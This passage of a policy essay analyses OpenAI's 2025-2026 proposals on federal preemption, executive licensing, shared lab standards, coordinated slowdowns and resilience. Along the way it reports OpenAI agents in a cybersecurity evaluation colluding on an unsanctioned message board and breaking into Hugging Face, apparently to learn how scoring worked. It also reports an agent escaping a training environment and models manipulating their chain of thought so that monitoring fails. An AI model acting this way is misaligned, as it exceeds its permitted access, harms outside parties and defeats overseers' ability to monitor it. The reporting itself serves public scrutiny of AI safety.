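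Fatima Faisal Khan (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, reviewed the blueprint provision by provision in a markup of the same title. Her most serious objection is that Congress could override state laws in a day, but CAISI will need years to develop its tests and certify outside assessors. If preemption came first, a federal system that did not yet work would replace SB 53, which is already in force. OpenAI writes that preemption should follow once the federal framework is "in place", so Congress could meet the objection by keeping state laws in force until CAISI is ready. But the blueprint does not define "in place", and a company that wants relief from state law has reason to prefer an early date.

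Khan also notes that the blueprint never defines "severe risk", although its rules on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability all depend on the term. Like the November post, the blueprint doesn't say how capable a model must be before the rules apply. A lab would write its own safety framework, report on its own compliance and decide what to redact. The yearly audit would test whether the lab had followed that framework, not whether its report was complete. Khan suggests that labs file an unredacted copy with a regulator, which seems an easy remedy.

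The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was more positive. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, he wrote that trading federal rules for preemption could be acceptable in principle if the details were good. Khan's markup mostly lists the details that OpenAI left out.

The best-known accusation against OpenAI's policy work that year came in April 2026, when Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, wrote that OpenAI was providing "cover for regulatory nihilism". As Goldman reports, he was responding to "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age", a separate 13-page paper in which OpenAI floated ideas such as public wealth funds and a shorter workweek. Leicht objected that such large reforms would not happen by themselves, and that OpenAI could have put its lobbying power behind them. The charge does not fit the blueprint well, since the blueprint lists duties that Congress could impose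 on OpenAI. Someone could make a similar complaint about the November post, where OpenAI asks for minimal rules now and doubts that regulation will do much later. But the post also says that accountability to public institutions should come first.

### Relying on the executive branch

The last step of OpenAI's November argument is the weakest, because legislatures can act in advance even if ordinary regulation would be too slow for superintelligence. Executive agencies get most of their powers from statutes, so a lawmaker who expects an emergency has good reason to decide beforehand what an agency may do, what triggers its powers and how a company can appeal. Congress could also shorten the usual process of publishing a proposed rule and taking comments. Khan warns against dropping that process, because public consultation makes it harder for companies to capture their regulator.

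OpenAI could reply that it never proposed to bypass legislatures, and that executive agencies have advantages Congress lacks. These agencies hold classified intelligence, can negotiate with other governments and can act in days. One of Khan's own examples supports OpenAI's case, because four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, there was still no settled definition of an incident that companies must report.

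The US executive branch acted quickly on AI in June 2026, although its concern was hacking ability, not superintelligence. Anthropic had announced in April that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 2 June Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order creating a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to their strongest models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use classified tests to decide which models qualified, whereas OpenAI had not named anyone to set a threshold. The order also states that it does not create mandatory licensing.

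Ten days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a confidential letter requiring it to deny all foreign nationals access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone. The legal basis was doubtful, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. The department relied on export controls and cited a rule about military intelligence users from a short list of countries, yet applied it to foreigners of every nationality. It also treated access to a model as an export of technology, although users see only the model's answers, not the code or the numerical weights that make it work. One company filed a lawsuit on 23 June, but the models were available again on 1 July, before a court could do much (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

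OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners on 26 June, at the government's request, and waited until July for approval of a wider launch. It said that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but had not published it by mid-October. The advocacy group Protect Democracy sued for information about the framework, according to Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026).

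Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the result is a "de facto" licensing system. No single step amounts to licensing, he says, but a company that has watched the government shut down a competitor's model will treat the next request as an order. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached the same conclusion from the other side of American politics. The label is hard to dispute because OpenAI waited for approval.

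Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but he objects that an administration with no published rules could favor its friends, for instance by giving one political party early access to a new model. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, adds that a government able to hold up a lab's revenue can extract concessions about its models' outputs. The decision also seems to have followed an Amazon report of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, rather than a formal test, as Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* noted.

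These events support OpenAI's belief that the executive branch can move quickly, but they count against relying on it without a statute. They also look nothing like the international coordination OpenAI had recommended, since the letter cut off citizens of allied countries too. By July, Lehane was writing that neither an "undefined federal process" nor a patchwork of state laws would work. OpenAI had published its blueprint before the export controls, so they were not what changed its mind about legislation.

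| Arrangement | Form | Could the government stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's November 2025 post | Close work with executive branches | Not stated |
| Executive order of 2 June 2026 | Voluntary access before release | Not under the order itself |
| Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic | Export controls on two named models | Yes, in effect, after release |
| OpenAI's blueprint | A law requiring evaluation before release | No |
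| Anthropic's June 2026 proposal, as Khan describes it | A testing law modeled on aviation safety | Yes, before or after release |

The blueprint would not have prevented the conflict over Fable 5. CAISI would have tested the model and recommended safeguards, but Anthropic could have released it anyway. A government that still thought the model too dangerous would have had to use export controls or some other power meant for a different purpose. Conner instead wants Congress to give the executive a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure and review by the courts. In early December 2026, Transformer described three major proposals in Congress that would let the government block dangerous models, none of which had become law.

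## Shared safety standards, slowing down, and resilience

Until Congress acts, US limits on frontier AI depend largely on state laws and on what labs agree to do themselves. In the November 2025 post, OpenAI asked frontier labs to agree on safety principles and to share safety research, lessons about new risks and "mechanisms to reduce race dynamics", or ways to ease the pressure to move faster than is safe. The post's one concrete example was a common standard for AI control evaluations, which usually test whether a lab's safeguards would hold even if a model tried to get around them.

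These requests would burden the labs to very different degrees. Publishing a method for detecting deception does a lab little harm. A warning about a new risk can reveal what an unreleased model can do, or invite a lawsuit. Slowing down hurts a lab the most, because competitors who keep going gain ground. OpenAI names no mechanism for reducing the race. *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* notes that OpenAI helped found the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but the November statement leaves the forum out, so readers cannot tell what the existing arrangements lacked.

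### The comparison with building codes

OpenAI compares shared lab standards with building codes and fire standards, which it says "have saved countless lives". Building codes work largely because they are law. A builder needs a permit, an independent inspector checks the site, and officials can refuse to let people move in. OpenAI asked the labs to agree on standards but did not call for permits, inspectors or penalties.

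The comparison better describes how standards begin. Private organizations drafted many early safety codes, and governments later wrote them into law. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Wojciech Zaremba, who heads AI resilience at the OpenAI Foundation, describes how electricity brought fires and electrocutions after it reached Manhattan in 1882, and how testing bodies and the National Electrical Code then made it safer. The labs' standards could follow the same path if legislators used them as a first draft.

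But engineers learned what to put in building codes from many separate accidents, and the labs may not get that chance with a catastrophic risk. There is also no agreed way to measure how well aligned a model is, so an inspector couldn't check it the way they can measure the width of a staircase.

OpenAI has since tried to fill some of the gaps. It helped found the Appia Foundation, which will write criteria that outside assessors can use to check whether models and companies meet a standard. In September 2026, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the labs modeled their plan on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers.

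FINRA is a private organization, but the law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join it. It can fine or expel its members, and a federal agency supervises it. Without similar powers, an authority for frontier AI could do little about a lab that left or never joined.

### What the post commits OpenAI to

OpenAI writes that research can inform a decision on "whether the whole field should slow development", but it does not promise to slow down. A lab could agree with this and continue at full speed until the whole field decided otherwise, and OpenAI names no test result that should prompt the decision. OpenAI was more specific in *Planning for AGI and beyond* in 2023. It favored public standards for when to stop a training run, and thought the most advanced efforts might at some point need to limit how fast they increased the computing power used for new models.

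The post restricts the deployment of superintelligence, but deployment comes late in a model's life. A lab first trains and tests the model, and may let its own staff use it for months. A model that is good at breaking into computers could do damage at any of those stages.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was evaluating their cybersecurity skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, adds that the agents kept to a rule against manipulating people but ignored other limits. He took this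 as evidence that a model may not apply the values it learned in training to new situations.

None of this broke the rule in the November post, because nobody had called these agents superintelligent and OpenAI was testing them rather than deploying them. The break-in still happened at an outside company. OpenAI already knew that risks could arise before release. Its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety policy from April 2025, has a section on strengthening safeguards before internal use and further development. The post could have briefly included the same idea.

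OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after the break-in, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026) reports that the state sued the company in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

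### How OpenAI's position hardened in 2026

The company had begun to ask for more even before the break-in. In June Altman and Pachocki proposed an international organization that could coordinate the leading AI efforts, "including slowing frontier development when needed", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. This revived the idea of an international authority, which the November post had left out, but it bound nobody. The Decoder also pointed out that the proposal was in tension with one of the plan's three main goals, to build an automated AI researcher.

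In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), released on 28 July, employees of the labs asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It had 1,134 signers at release, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), and its signers soon included Pachocki and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. SmarterX reported that Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording.

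Fortune (2026) called the letter careful and slightly vague. The letter asks for the ability to slow down, without asking anyone to do so. Its contribution was an admission by people inside the labs that the tools for a coordinated slowdown did not exist and that competition discouraged each company from slowing alone.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem in its title. In a prisoner's dilemma, each lab would be better off if all of them slowed than if all of them raced, but each gains by racing whatever the others do. Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, had questioned in April whether coordinating was really so hard. Altman, Amodei, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis are all caught up in the race and all say that AI is very dangerous, so she asked why they couldn't simply talk to one another and agree.

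Her question is a good one, and a short delay might need little more than that. A longer one would also have to include Meta and the leading Chinese developers, and each lab would need a way to check that the others had stopped. The labs would also need to know when to stop. *Coordinated Pausing*, which asks how developers could pause together if one of them found a dangerous model, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought labs should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Agreement on the principle is therefore not new, and the difficulty is deciding which capabilities are dangerous enough to justify a pause.

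Pachocki's essay of 6 September went further than the November post. He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". He wanted "widely mandated safety bars for continued development", which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce, and he hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common in the meantime. Safety bars for development would cover training and testing as well as deployment.

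One of Pachocki's reasons was that OpenAI was losing its main way of monitoring its models, which is reading their chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). He reported that this was becoming less reliable because models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, have become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing anything out.

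He still directs OpenAI's research toward recursive self-improvement because he believes it is the only way to stay at the frontier. Every other leading lab could justify racing in the same way, so his call for mandatory rules matters more than his hope for voluntary restraint.

Three days later, Lehane (2026) turned some of this into company policy in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. He wrote that OpenAI would "slow or stop the development or deployment" of systems it could not sufficiently safeguard, and called for mandatory national regulation. He also wanted a law requiring labs to promptly notify an outside organization if a model under development got past its security and into protected systems, as had happened to Hugging Face.

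Lehane's promise may have some legal force. He ties it to the Preparedness Framework, and California's SB 53 requires the largest frontier developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish under the law. But OpenAI writes the framework, can revise it, and decides when a risk has become unacceptable.

The standards proposal of 21 September was more technical. OpenAI wanted countries to agree on how to measure progress toward recursive self-improvement, which automated research should trigger immediate human review, and how to rank incidents by severity. The incident standards would cover tests before deployment as well as real-world use, an OpenAI official told Curi (2026, *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track*). Under such a standard, the Hugging Face break-in would have counted as an incident even though it happened in a test. OpenAI wrote that the standards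 "would not be licenses" or approval requirements, and that each government would decide whether to adopt them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*).

On 29 September several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. The title is misleading because the administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI (Arnold & Porter, 2026, *What's In A Name?*). In early December the White House set deadlines for the accord. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026).

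The accord comes closest to the post's idea of standards shared by several labs, and it adds auditors and deadlines. But no law backs it, and the auditors could be in place a month before there are common standards to check labs against.

On 30 November OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, a proposal signed by Altman and Brockman. A year earlier, OpenAI's rule would have allowed a lab to deploy any superintelligent system it could align and control. Altman and Brockman now argued that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). They therefore want labs to agree on limits to how capable AI becomes relative to people, and to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The limits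 could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve.

They suggest measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. For each token, or piece of a word, the model assigns a probability *p* to the token that actually comes next. Over *N* tokens, the perplexity is

exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*)

A model's perplexity is 4 if it gives every correct token a probability of one in four, 2 if it gives each a probability of one in two, and 1 if it predicts every token perfectly.

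A perplexity score has serious weaknesses as the basis for an agreement, despite the convenience of a single number. Labs divide text into tokens differently and would have to use the same test text. Pachocki, who proposed the measure, concedes that scores are hard to compare across labs and do not capture the gains from chain-of-thought reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published scores on its own internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. Perplexity also does not measure a model's capability relative to people, which is what OpenAI wants to limit.

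OpenAI's idea for the first threshold is that developers should still be able to monitor what a model does. Pachocki says monitoring is deteriorating, so an honest test might soon halt some development. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman do not say where the limit lies, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Faisal adds that they did not mention government involvement, although Lehane had been asking for mandatory law in September.

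| Proposal or commitment | What it would do | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 post | Forbid deploying superintelligence without reliable control | Not stated |
| Altman and Pachocki, June 2026 | Slow frontier development when needed | A proposed international organization |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July | Develop tools for pacing automated AI research | Not stated |
| Pachocki, 6 September | Set safety bars for continued development | Auditors, agencies or international bodies |
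| Lehane, 9 September | Slow or stop systems that OpenAI cannot safeguard | OpenAI, and possibly California |
| Standards proposal, 21 September | Measure automated research and report incidents | Governments that choose to adopt it |
| White House accord, 29 September | Create safety teams and outside audits | Voluntary |
| Altman and Brockman, 30 November | Limit AI's capability relative to people | Not stated |

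The labs have nevertheless slowed down without an agreement. OpenAI wrote that it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped a training environment, and that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". On 30 November Amodei said that Anthropic would delay the initial training of its next models by at least six weeks, according to Faisal. So a frontier lab can stop for a while on its own, but neither company has shown that it could stop for as long as a hard alignment problem might take to solve.

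### The resilience ecosystem

A resilience ecosystem deals with harms that the labs and the law fail to prevent. OpenAI considers such an ecosystem essential, whether AI develops slowly or quickly, and Narayanan and Kapoor also favor resilience. The company's model is cybersecurity, which protects the internet through software, encryption protocols, standards, monitoring systems and emergency response teams. OpenAI writes that these reduced the risk "to a level society could live with" without eliminating it. It does not say what the AI equivalent of each would be.

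Some of the counterparts are fairly clear. The counterpart to security software could be tools that find and fix flaws before attackers do, or screening by companies that make DNA to order. A California bill that Lehane endorsed would require such screening. Incident severity levels are a kind of standard. Monitoring could include watching what agents do inside a lab and detecting new disease outbreaks early.

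Encryption is harder to match in AI. A good cipher protects a message from every attacker as long as the mathematical problem behind it stays hard. Pachocki writes that there is no satisfactory theory of how models generalize from their training, so no lab can give a comparable assurance about a model's behavior. Emergency teams can often contain a software flaw by getting people to install a fix, but nobody can recall an open model that thousands of people have already copied.

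The comparison is also weak because AI leaves less time to adapt. Zaremba writes that society took millennia to become resilient to fire and decades to become resilient to electricity, but has only years to do so for AI. The stakes differ too, since a level of risk people can tolerate for credit card fraud would be far too high for engineered pandemics.

It is also less clear who the defender is. A bank pays for security because it loses money when thieves get in. With AI, the harm may fall on people who never dealt with the developer, as it did when OpenAI's test spilled over into Hugging Face. Pachocki expects the line between misuse and a model's own misaligned actions to blur, so a victim may not know whether to blame a criminal or a lab's agents. In *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI argues that distributing power widely is safer because more of the world can help build resilience. Wide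 distribution gives more people the means to defend themselves, but it also gives attackers better tools.

Resilience can also conflict with slowing down. Pachocki's strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is that defenders will need them against other AI. A pause would give hospitals and power companies time to secure their systems with existing models, but it would also give less careful developers time to catch up. Which effect is larger depends mainly on how many developers join the pause.

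Zaremba wrote that the OpenAI Foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in resilience grants, in a program covering biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. That is about half a percent of the foundation's $25 billion commitment to health and resilience.

The work on model safety is meant to support independent institutions that evaluate models. Because the foundation controls OpenAI, an evaluator that depended on its grants would have a reason to judge the company leniently. Governments could reduce that conflict of interest by funding some of the evaluators.

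### The cryptography warning

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, and they are withholding their methods and the names of the algorithms. They say there is no immediate threat to the public and that the newer US standards, designed to resist quantum computers, are unaffected. Both companies now plan to switch to those standards in the first half of 2027.

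Two rival companies jointly warned governments and the public about a new risk before releasing the models that had found it, which is close to what OpenAI recommended in its November post. The Record (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed the discovery was new and valid.

It was also an unusually easy case, because cryptographers already had replacement standards and security researchers have long experience keeping a flaw secret while others fix it. A lab that discovered its models could deceive their monitors would have no replacement for those monitors to recommend.

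The US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, according to Digg (2026) in *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*. The companies' statement announced new safeguards and limits on access to the findings, but no pause. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, arguing that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs.
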